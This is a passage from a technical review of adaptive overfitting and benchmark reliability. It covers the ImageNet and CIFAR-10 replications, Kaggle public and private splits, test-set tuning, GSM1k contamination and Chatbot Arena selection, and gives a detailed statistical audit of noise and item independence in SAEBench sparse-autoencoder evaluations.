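and on CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. Each point gained on the old test set therefore went with more than a point gained on the new one. Had later designers mostly exploited accidents of the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new images. Only close competitors traded places. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images and the fourth-placed model came first, but those two had been just 0.4 points apart.

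### How much of the fall came from reuse?

Recht and colleagues divide the fall into three parts. Let $a$ and $a'$ be a model's measured accuracy on the old and new test sets, and $p$ and $p'$ its true accuracy on images of the old and new kind. Then

$$a - a' = (a - p) + (p - p') + (p' - a').$$

The brackets give, in order, the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap and the sampling error of the new test set. Sampling error is at most about one point for 10,000 images, so it can't explain an 11-point fall. The two gaps can't be separated using a single model, so the researchers compared many models of different ages, assuming that later ones had had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set.

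They also showed how large a distribution gap can be. From the same pool of Flickr photographs, they built two more ImageNet test sets using images that workers had picked more often. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set for the set with the highest selection frequencies, and 11.8 points lower for the set that matched the original frequencies. All three sets contained correctly labelled images from one source, but the choice of images changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet.

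This doesn't prove that a distribution gap caused the 11.8-point fall. Recht and colleagues call that their leading hypothesis, but concede that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the order and the slope unchanged. The best check is to look at models that had little chance to adapt to the test set. Fisher vectors, the leading method before neural networks, fell by 11.0 points on ImageNet. Arora and Zhang point out that a drop of that size in such an old method can't come from overfitting to this test set.

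Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing a model at 35% with one at 98%, because a model near the ceiling has few errors to add. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model that helps. Suppose that image difficulty follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that a classifier with skill $s$ gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy is then

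$$\Phi\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right).$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to an accuracy recovers the fraction in the brackets. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier, old or new, should lose the same amount on this scale. The last column of the table applies this conversion to some of the published accuracies.

| Benchmark and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Fall in points | Fall on the difficulty scale |
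|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

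On CIFAR-10 the falls are practically identical. Harder images alone would therefore produce the steep slope of 1.69, so the slope doesn't mean that newer models had become especially robust. On ImageNet the newer networks lose slightly more than the old methods. If the best network had lost only as much as Fisher vectors did, it would have scored about 73.6% on the new images instead of 72.2%. Adaptivity could explain this gap of roughly a point, but sampling error or a wider spread of difficulty in the new images could explain it equally well.

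### Kaggle's hidden test data

Competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants build models for a shared dataset, avoid most of this uncertainty. Kaggle divides the test examples, normally at random, into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for both parts, see their public score throughout the competition, and learn their private score only at the end. A random split leaves no distribution gap, so the difference between the two scores directly estimates the adaptivity gap.

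Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They focused on the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In 33 of these, including one with more than 35,000 submissions, private scores rose with public ones across all submissions.

They then looked at the top tenth of submissions, which should be the most adapted to the public data. In one of the four largest competitions, on predicting insurance purchases, this group's public scores were about one point higher than its private scores. In another, on speech recognition, the private scores were about one point higher.

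The strictest check compared each gap with what a random split would produce. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, the order expected from mild adaptive overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues caution that many submissions resemble each other, so one unlucky split can affect thousands of them at once. Also, with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a trivial gap is statistically detectable.

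Five of the 34 competitions had clearly higher public than private scores:

- In a robotics competition, the organisers confirmed that the two parts were not properly random samples of the same data.
- A competition on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people.
- One competition had just 90 public test examples.
- Two others had only 209 and 100 private ones.

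Roelofs and colleagues don't count any of these as adaptive overfitting. They are clearly right about the robotics competition. The cases with small public test sets are harder to dismiss, because adaptive overfitting is easiest under those conditions and the data can't separate it from noise. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples, while each of SAEBench's probing tasks has 1,000.

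The study covered only classification, and Roelofs and colleagues ask whether contests to predict quantities would show more overfitting. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) offers a little evidence that they don't. In six forecasting contests, repeated use of one validation set caused no substantial overfitting, possibly because contestants could see their public leaderboard scores fall when they began to overfit.

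### Tuning on the test set deliberately

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran a controlled experiment to measure how much tuning on the test set inflates scores. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a set of artificial digit signals), and three small language tasks. In each run they drew a new random split of the data and trained 30 versions of an architecture with different settings. They then chose the best version twice, once by validation score and once by test score. The inflation is the difference between the two winners' test scores.

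The average inflation was 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 to 1.6 on MNIST-1D and 0.2 to 2.8 on the language tasks. In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When the researchers tuned all eight architectures on the test set, their ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent architectures swapped places, but the two were too close to separate.

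The effect was much larger when only one architecture was tuned on the test set and its rivals were tuned on validation data. Given this advantage one at a time, 18 of the 40 architectures overtook at least one rival. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues in which a single model, deliberately tuned on test data, reached the top ranks of a set of drug-discovery leaderboards.

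The stable rankings are averages over 30 runs. Rankings from individual runs were much less consistent, even without any tuning on the test set. Eight architectures form 28 pairs, and an average of 2.5 to 7.2 of those pairs switched order between two runs, depending on the benchmark. A designer who compares two architectures only once can easily get their order wrong without any adaptive overfitting.

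The experiment also leaves out much of a design loop, because its 30 versions were drawn at random and none depended on the scores of earlier ones. It therefore measures the luck in picking the best of 30, and Fregonara and colleagues expect that manual tuning or a smarter search could overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that, in existing data from automated tuning, about 40% of runs showed some harm from tuning too hard on validation scores.

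### Why was the damage so small?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and most of them could be true together.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, 2019) argue that models are too similar to overfit in many different ways. If an older model's score is accurate and a new model gets nearly the same images right, the new score must be close to accurate too. Across 66 ImageNet models, the average pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been independent.

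By the standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models, all fixed in advance, on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still have every score within one percentage point of its true value, with 95% confidence. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. It rises to 100 million if we also assume that models make independent mistakes on every image that isn't easy for all of them. Arora and Zhang object that this assumption is difficult to verify. Mania and colleagues agree that it isn't exactly true, but they think the real agreement between models makes their estimate too low.

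The measured similarity by itself gives only moderate protection. For two models with about 76% accuracy, agreement on 85% of images corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their results. With that correlation, luck is expected to raise the best score among many equally good models by a little over a third less than if their results were independent. Mania and colleagues also examined 20 networks from an automated architecture search on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. These agreed on 97.5% of images, but this again corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, because models that are nearly always right agree on most images anyway.

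The number of classes probably explains part of ImageNet's resistance to overfitting, since Feldman and colleagues showed that a thousand possible labels make deliberate overfitting slow. But it can't explain the Kaggle results in general. Forty of the 120 competitions used AUC, a score normally used for yes-or-no problems, and Roelofs and colleagues saw much the same pattern in those competitions as in the others, although they couldn't calculate error bars for the AUC scores.

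Another possibility is that real researchers use past scores less cleverly than the theory's worst-case analyst. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, represent what an analyst knows by a state $h_t$, which changes with each new answer $a$ from the test set:

$$h_t = \psi_t(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

A "progressive" analyst gradually forgets. Any difference between two earlier states shrinks by a factor of at least $\lambda$ in each round, where $\lambda$ is below 1. For such an analyst, Zrnic and Hardt prove that after $t$ rounds of $d$ questions each on $n$ samples, a suitable way of answering keeps the error to the order of

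$$\sqrt{\frac{K(\lambda)\, d \log t}{n}}, \qquad K(\lambda) = \frac{\log(1/(1-\lambda))}{\log(1/\lambda)}.$$

The error therefore grows very slowly with the number of rounds, as it does for designs fixed in advance. But $K$ depends heavily on how quickly the analyst forgets. $K$ is 1 for $\lambda = 0.5$, about 22 for 0.9 and about 460 for 0.99. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for "conservative" analysts, who give less and less weight to new answers, but their result relies on adding noise to the answers, which ordinary benchmarks don't do.

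Arora and Zhang call the idea of short memory an interesting but ultimately untestable hypothesis about the sociology of researchers. The idea also fits cumulative design poorly, because a researcher may forget an old score, but the change it justified stays in the code and influences every later design. For example, BatchTopK SAEs still contain the main idea of TopK.

Arora and Zhang argue that successful designs overfit little because they have short descriptions. Anyone can use this idea to calculate a limit on overfitting for a published model. The limits rule out a collapse of the ImageNet results, but they are too loose to explain why the observed overfitting was close to zero. They allow the true errors of ResNet-152 and of DenseNet-264, a later network, to be nearly three percentage points higher than measured. The two measured errors are only 0.8 points apart, so the calculation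 can't confirm which network is better.

The size of the test sets probably matters at least as much as any of these. For a model with 75% accuracy, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.2 points on 50,000 images and 1.4 points on 1,000. Chance variation is therefore about seven times as large on the smaller set, so a designer who picks the highest score can benefit more from luck. A smaller benchmark lacks the protection of a large test set, however similar the designs are or however much the designers forget.

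### New arithmetic problems for language models

Language models can also score too well because of contamination, where test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A contaminated model can memorise answers even if nobody chose a design by its test score. In adaptive overfitting, information about the test set reaches the design only through scores. Both problems can lead to a lower score on new test items, so the drop alone doesn't show which one caused it.

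For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had human annotators write 1,205 new problems without help from language models. The new set, GSM1k, was designed to match GSM8k, a widely used public benchmark of school arithmetic, in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people had to find the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets. The new problems were therefore no harder than the old ones, but Recht and colleagues could not establish this for their images.

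Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and almost every size and version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse. The leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. The affected models could still solve problems they hadn't seen. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the old test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, didn't assign the old questions an especially high probability. The Llemma models did, and their training data had included some of those questions, but their scores barely fell.

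Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is only part of the explanation. They suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chose the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Choosing by score would be adaptive overfitting, but they can't tell from their data how much it contributed. It is the more relevant possibility for SAEs, because memorised labels would do little to help an SAE that learns only to reconstruct activations.

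### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model there in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues used simulations and private models of their own to show that choosing the best of several versions raises the published rating. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

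The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of this. In a reply that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, they said they publish a score only for the model a company releases. But a company can look at all its private scores before deciding which model to release, so this rule doesn't prevent selection. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that any provider may test several versions, and that the selection bias quickly disappears as new votes come in.

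Chatbot Arena has no fixed test items, so votes from other users will lower the rating of a version that won by luck. But a version that suits the tastes of Arena users will keep its rating, even if it is no more useful to anyone else. More votes won't fix this, because the fault is in what the leaderboard measures.

Singh and colleagues also describe how companies can gain an advantage by training on Arena data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This advantage is closer to contamination than to repeated testing, because the model trains on material that resembles the test.

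They recommend that the operators permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. SAEBench's maintainers would find such rules hard to enforce because designers run the benchmark on their own computers, and nobody else knows how many variants they tried.

### Where the debate stands in 2026

Researchers now broadly accept the results from image classification and Kaggle. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says that its authors were "deeply surprised" by them, and discusses them under a heading that says overfitting was not the main issue. In his book on benchmarks, Hardt argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, and that the scores matter less. This fits the ImageNet replication, where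 every model scored lower on the new images but the ranking stayed nearly the same.

The 2026 experiment by Fregonara and colleagues supports that view only for models that were given the same opportunity for tuning. A new SAE architecture often doesn't meet this condition. Its designer may have adjusted it many times in response to SAEBench scores, then compared it with baselines that someone else trained once. A similar unequal comparison changed many rankings in the experiment.

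## How precise are SAEBench scores, and how many independent items stand behind them?

The more SAEBench scores vary when the SAE stays the same, the more a designer can benefit from luck. Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, measured this variation in a May 2026 audit of six evaluations: sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and RAVEL. Chanin also tested whether the scores distinguish different SAEs and whether they match the ground truth on synthetic data. The audit leaves out feature absorption, which tests for one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

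### Noise in the score of a single SAE

Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with five random seeds, on a public SAE with about 65,000 latents that Google had trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE never changed, so all the variation between runs is reseed noise. Let $s$ be the standard deviation across the five runs. If a designer evaluates two SAEs once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Chanin derives a minimum reliable difference from this, using the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

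$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s.$$

Two equally good SAEs should show a score gap this large in only 5% of comparisons. The multiplier would be 2.77 if the noise level were known exactly. It is larger because five runs give only a rough estimate, and the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one.

The last column of the table is 2.5 times $s$, the expected luck of the best of 100 equally good designs with independent errors.

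| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference | Expected luck, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| RAVEL, change to the intended attribute | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.048 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
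| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.055 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.025 |

Noise varies widely between metrics. The smallest reliable difference between two SAEs is 0.004 on one-latent sae-probes and 0.035 on the original one-latent probing metric. On TPP with 50 latents removed, it is almost as large as the score itself.

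Most of the noise in one-latent probing probably comes from steps before testing, such as choosing the latent. Even if every seed drew 1,000 new test examples for each of the 35 tasks, this sampling would make the average accuracy vary by only about 0.002, too little to explain most of the noise. If two latents are almost equally good for identifying nurses, a small change in the training examples could change which one the probe uses. That choice matters less when the probe can use five latents, which would fit the lower noise in the five-latent row.

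RAVEL's combined score varies much less than the two scores it averages. The standard deviation is 0.019 for the score that measures changing the intended attribute and 0.018 for the score that measures leaving other attributes alone. Their errors evidently cancel, so a run that changes the intended attribute more also disturbs the others more.

Chanin repeated the measurement on three more SAEs, for Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same general pattern, but the exact thresholds differed. One-latent probing had a standard deviation of 0.004 on a smaller Gemma SAE, less than half the value in the table. Chanin says the values vary between SAEs by up to about twofold, but some rows of the published tables vary far more. For SCR with 500 latents removed, the standard deviation was 0.007 on Llama and 0.060 on GPT-2.

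Averaging several runs reduces the noise. With $S$ runs per SAE, the threshold becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S},$$

which is about $2.3\,s$ for three runs and $1.5\,s$ for five. The audit gives $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, but these don't follow from its own formula and would make researchers overconfident.

### What selection does to a noisy score

The minimum reliable difference applies to one planned comparison. Suppose a designer tries 100 variants that are all as good as the baseline, then compares the best one with the baseline on one-latent probing. If the errors are independent, the best variant's score is about 0.023 too high. The chance of beating an equal baseline by the threshold of 0.035 is about 0.3% for a single variant but about 10% for the best of the 100, so a designer who applies the threshold correctly can still report a false improvement.

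Making the scores deterministic, as Karvonen and colleagues require, only hides this luck. If all 100 variants run under the same seed, some will do well because that seed's training examples happened to suit their latents. Rerunning the winner under that seed gives the same inflated score, which makes the result look more reliable than it is.

The figure of 0.023 is probably too high for nearly identical variants, because their errors are correlated when they share a seed. Nobody has measured how strong that correlation is.

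To check a winner, a designer could rerun sparse probing on it and the baseline under five new seeds in under two hours. Karvonen and colleagues report that sparse probing takes about 15 minutes of setup and three minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card.

A claim about an architecture also has to allow for variation in training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores for SAEs trained from five different seeds on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For one configuration, one-latent accuracy on the 113 tasks was 0.765 with a standard deviation of 0.004, about four times Chanin's reseed noise. The standard deviation of RAVEL's combined score was 0.009, about nine times the reseed noise. These SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth of the usual amount for SAEBench's baselines, and longer training might make them more alike. With the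 same 3.93 multiplier applied to this variation, two architectures with one trained SAE each would have to differ by about 0.016 on one-latent sae-probes, instead of 0.004.

### Can the scores separate similar designs?

Even a metric with little noise can't reliably distinguish SAE designs if their scores differ by less than that noise. To test for this, Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each. They were a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents, and the same pair with 100. Chanin scored them repeatedly during training, then divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical variation between checkpoints of a single SAE.

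A ratio of 1 means choosing the better SAE from one checkpoint is close to guessing at random. Reconstruction error had a ratio of 14. The ratios for sae-probes were between 5.4 and 6.6, and those for the original sparse probing were between 2.8 and 4.2. The ratio for automated interpretability was only 1.8, and those for RAVEL's two component scores were 1.0 or below.

The other panel is closer to everyday design work. It has four Matryoshka variants that differ only in how many nested dictionary sizes, from one to four, the training procedure draws at each step. Chanin trained every variant from three seeds on 300 million tokens, for a total of 12 SAEs. The panel includes scores for each SAE from nine checkpoints after warm-up.

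With this arrangement, Chanin could divide the variance of each score into the parts that come from the variant, the training seed, and the checkpoint. The table shows some of the 34 metrics.

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, combined score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
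| TPP, 10 latents removed | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In a simulation with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 20% less than once in a thousand trials, so Chanin treats anything above 20% as a clear signal. Only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 20%: four that measure reconstruction or the share of latents still alive, RAVEL's combined score, and sae-probes with one and five latents. For one-latent probing in its original form, the training seed mattered about 14 times as much as the design choice under test.

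RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. The simulation treated all scores as independent, but checkpoints from one training run share a seed. Each variant's average covers three seeds, so if the variants made no difference, the variance between their averages should be about a third of the variance between seeds. For RAVEL's combined score, the variance between averages is 2.9 times that expected value, below the 4.1 required by a standard F-test at the 5% level. The two sae-probes scores pass the test easily, with ratios of about 10 and 8.

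On nine of the 34 metrics, including the original one-latent probing and SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, a different variant came first for each of the three training seeds. On these metrics, a designer who trained only one SAE per variant would have reported a winner determined largely by the seed. But the count of nine is little evidence by itself, because if the winner were random every time, three different winners would appear on about 13 of the 34 metrics (38%). Chanin notes this too and relies on the variance shares instead.

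Even the steadiest metrics differed on which variant was best. Reconstruction error was best with a single nested size for all three seeds, while five-latent sae-probes scores were best with two. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 across the four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 across the Matryoshka variants. A designer who reports several metrics for a small change can therefore expect at least one to improve, even if the change didn't help.

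### Do higher scores mean better SAEs?

Chanin used SynthSAEBench, a benchmark Chanin co-developed, to check whether the scores track quality. Each of its artificial activations is a sum of a few feature directions from a known list of 16,384. The 35 test SAEs covered five designs and had 4,096 latents each, so they had room for only about the most frequent quarter of the features.

Because the true features are known, Chanin could measure an SAE's quality directly, both by how closely its directions match the true ones and by how accurately its latents switch on and off with the right features. A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as at least one of these measures.

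Sparse probing did reasonably well. For concepts within the SAEs' capacity, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. But the scores saturated early, and with 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 99% for nearly every SAE, although their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two good SAEs could therefore have almost the same probing score but differ considerably in quality.

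Probing also doesn't test the SAE's decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions in a real Gemma SAE, so that every latent had the wrong direction, the sparse-probing score only fell from 0.858 to 0.857. The sae-probes and automated-interpretability scores didn't change noticeably either, because all three metrics use only the encoder's output. RAVEL's combined score, however, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. So sae-probes, the most reliable metric in the audit, can't detect a design change that damages only the decoder.

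TPP and SCR did worse. With ten latents removed, TPP had essentially no correlation with the match in directions (−0.03). The correlation rose to 0.42 when the test used features that the SAEs had no room to represent, although a good metric should show no correlation there. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores at the largest setting. Even with ten latents, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

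Both scores can also fall as an SAE trains. On the real language model, TPP declined for all four SAEs in the first panel when at least 50 latents were removed. SCR with ten latents removed declined for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin considers this clearly wrong because it would mean that training makes an SAE worse. The declines alone don't prove that the scores are wrong, since longer training might split some concepts across more latents. That explanation is less likely for SCR at large settings, where the score conflicts with measured quality in the synthetic results.

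Chanin advises researchers not to use either metric. This advice is convincing for TPP and for SCR with 50 or more latents removed. It is less convincing for SCR with ten latents removed, which tracked quality fairly well on the main synthetic data and separated the four very different SAEs about as well as the original probing did. Chanin also argues that this version's correlation with quality fell from 0.90 to −0.10 when the synthetic data changed. But each of those figures comes from five trained SAEs, and with five, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5.

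The verdict affects some of SAEBench's best-known results. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30 to 40% for such designs on SCR and absorption. Noise can't explain margins that large, but a large margin on SCR is weaker evidence of quality than it seemed in 2025. In November 2026, Gupte and colleagues still reported SCR and TPP as complementary evidence, with sparse probing as their main measure, and found that the TPP results changed sign between layers and generations.

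Chanin lists several limits of the audit. The tests of real SAEs at different stages of training all use Gemma-2-2B, and the Matryoshka variants may not have finished improving after 300 million tokens. Three training seeds are the minimum for splitting the variance into components, so the estimate of each component is imprecise. The synthetic activations represent only one kind of artificial model, and they can't be used to test automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real language. A metric that passed every check could still be biased on a real language model in ways that nobody can detect without knowing the model's true features.

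### Automated interpretability and the choice of pipeline

Chanin's figure of 0.004 for automated interpretability applies when the text corpus, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the prompts stay the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) varied such choices one at a time for SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It used four kinds of score, of which "detection" is closest to SAEBench's.

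For all four scores and both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE's architecture did. Architecture's share was highest, at 11%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the choice of corpus accounted for 50%.

The scores of individual latents were especially unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of variance due to lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means every latent keeps its score when the procedure changes. When only the random draw of example passages changed, the value for detection was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. A latent that looked easy to interpret with one set of passages was therefore barely more likely than others to look so with another. Rewording the descriptions mattered much less, with values of 0.82 and 0.93.

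These results are consistent with the low noise Chanin found, because SAEBench averages scores across 1,000 latents and errors in individual scores largely cancel. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that average scores were mostly stable. But changing the corpus moved the average detection score on Pythia-160M from 0.655 to 0.688. That difference of 0.033 is about twice Chanin's minimum reliable difference for automated interpretability, although the two studies score detection slightly differently. Scores from two papers that use different corpora therefore can't be compared as precisely as reseeding suggests.

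SAEBench prevents that problem by giving everyone the same corpus, but designs can then overfit to its passages. Van der Ben and colleagues held the scoring model and layer constant and had at most 267 latents per condition, so their variance shares are approximate.

Some evaluations are further complicated because the SAE determines where the measurement takes place. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) studied a common test of a latent's importance, which switches the latent off at the token where it is most active and measures how much the model's output changes. He trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, so that each latent had a counterpart in the other five. On Gemma-2-2B, any two SAEs agreed on the most active token for only 13.9% of latents. With a quarter as much text, they agreed for 18.1%, so adding text reduced agreement.

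When Noël measured each SAE at its own preferred tokens, 7.6% of the variance looked like disagreement between the SAEs about particular latents, but at shared tokens that share was indistinguishable from zero. His experiment covers only this kind of test, but SAEBench's automated interpretability test also uses some passages that activate the latent. Two SAE designs may therefore be scored on partly different items, and it is hard to say how many they share.

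### What counts as one test item?

Reseeding measures how much a score varies on the same concepts, but not whether a gain would extend to others. Designers mostly want SAEs for concepts that nobody has labelled in advance. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled tests cover only a small part of what a language model represents. If the aim is to generalise to new concepts, the natural test item is a labelled concept, such as "nurse", rather than a single biography.

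The difference is easy to see in a comparison of two designs on $m$ tasks. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true gain from one concept to another, and let $e$ be the error in one task's measured gain that comes from having few examples. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the average gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + e^2}{m}}.$$

More examples per task reduce $e$ but do not change $\tau$. Suppose a new design gains one percentage point on average over 35 tasks, $e$ is 1.2 points, and $\tau$, the standard deviation of the true gain between concepts, is 4 points. The gain is about five standard errors above zero for these 35 concepts, so it is almost certainly real for them. It is only 1.4 standard errors above zero as an estimate for concepts in general, and a different set of 35 could easily have shown no average gain.

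Noël traces the argument to a 1973 paper by the psycholinguist Herbert Clark about the same problem in psychology. If people in an experiment recognise 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, testing more people makes it more certain that they recognise these nouns faster than these verbs, but other nouns and verbs might give a different result. An analysis that treats the people as a sample but the words as fixed makes a claim about nouns in general look far more certain than it is. Psycholinguists responded with statistical models that treat both the people and the words as samples.

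In SAEBench, the biographies correspond to the people and the professions to the words. Treating the concepts as fixed is correct for someone who cares only about those professions, products and languages, but it understates the uncertainty for someone who wants to know whether Matryoshka SAEs represent concepts in general better than TopK SAEs do.

The choice of test item also changes how much adaptive overfitting is possible in principle. The table uses the description-length limit from the statistics of holdout reuse at 95% confidence, for a design that can be identified with 20 bits (about a million possible combinations of settings).

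| What counts as an item | Number of items | Limit on the inflation of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Each test example in sae-probes | about 220,000 | 0.006 |
| Each test example in the original probing | 35,000 | 0.016 |
| Each test example in one task | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| Each task in sae-probes | 113 | 0.27 |
| Each task in the original probing | 35 | 0.49 |
| Each dataset in the original probing | 5 | No useful limit |

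Twenty bits of design choices can hardly distort the average score if the independent items are examples, but could in theory account for almost any improvement in the literature if the items are tasks.

These limits are pessimistic, partly because they cover any task accuracy from 0 to 1. If accuracies on yes-or-no tasks stay between 0.5 and 1, the limits halve to about 0.14 for 113 tasks and 0.25 for 35. Comparisons between designs are even less prone to error, because a task that is hard for one design is usually hard for the others. If a new design never changes a task's accuracy by more than 0.1 in either direction, the limits on a false gain are about 0.05 for 113 tasks and 0.10 for 35. Both are larger than the gains that designers usually need to detect.

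### Tasks that share a source

The tasks aren't independent either. The original 35 come from five datasets, and each involves deciding whether a text belongs to one class rather than the others in its group. A nurse's biography can be a positive example for "nurse" and a negative one for "professor". If a design change helps latents detect the style of these biographies, it will probably improve scores on several profession tasks together. Reporting them as separate tasks then overstates how widely the change helped.

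The 113 tasks in sae-probes are more varied, but they also form clusters. In Kantamneni and colleagues' list, 53 come from two earlier collections, and all 113 from fewer than 30 sources. Three tasks involve identifying whether an address is in Manhattan, Brooklyn or the Bronx, and six involve the occupations of people in Wikidata. Seven tasks, on Amazon reviews, programming languages and news topics, come from SAEBench itself, so gains on both versions of sparse probing are not quite independent evidence.

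How much the clusters matter depends on how similarly design changes affect tasks from one source. For clusters of equal size $c$, with a correlation $\rho$ between the gains on any two tasks in a cluster, the effective number of tasks is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (c - 1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, 35 tasks in five equal clusters would be worth about 16 independent tasks. A version of the formula for unequal clusters gives about 30 for the 113 tasks. The value 0.2 is an assumption, but anyone with per-task scores for a range of SAEs could estimate the real value.

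A larger problem is that the tasks are not a random sample of all concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues gathered available datasets that suited yes-or-no questions, and had originally collected many of them for other purposes. The limits above assume a random sample, so they apply at best to other concepts that researchers might have collected in the same way. Even with thousands of such tasks, researchers would still have to judge whether a gain would extend to something like deception or planning, for which labelled text is scarce.

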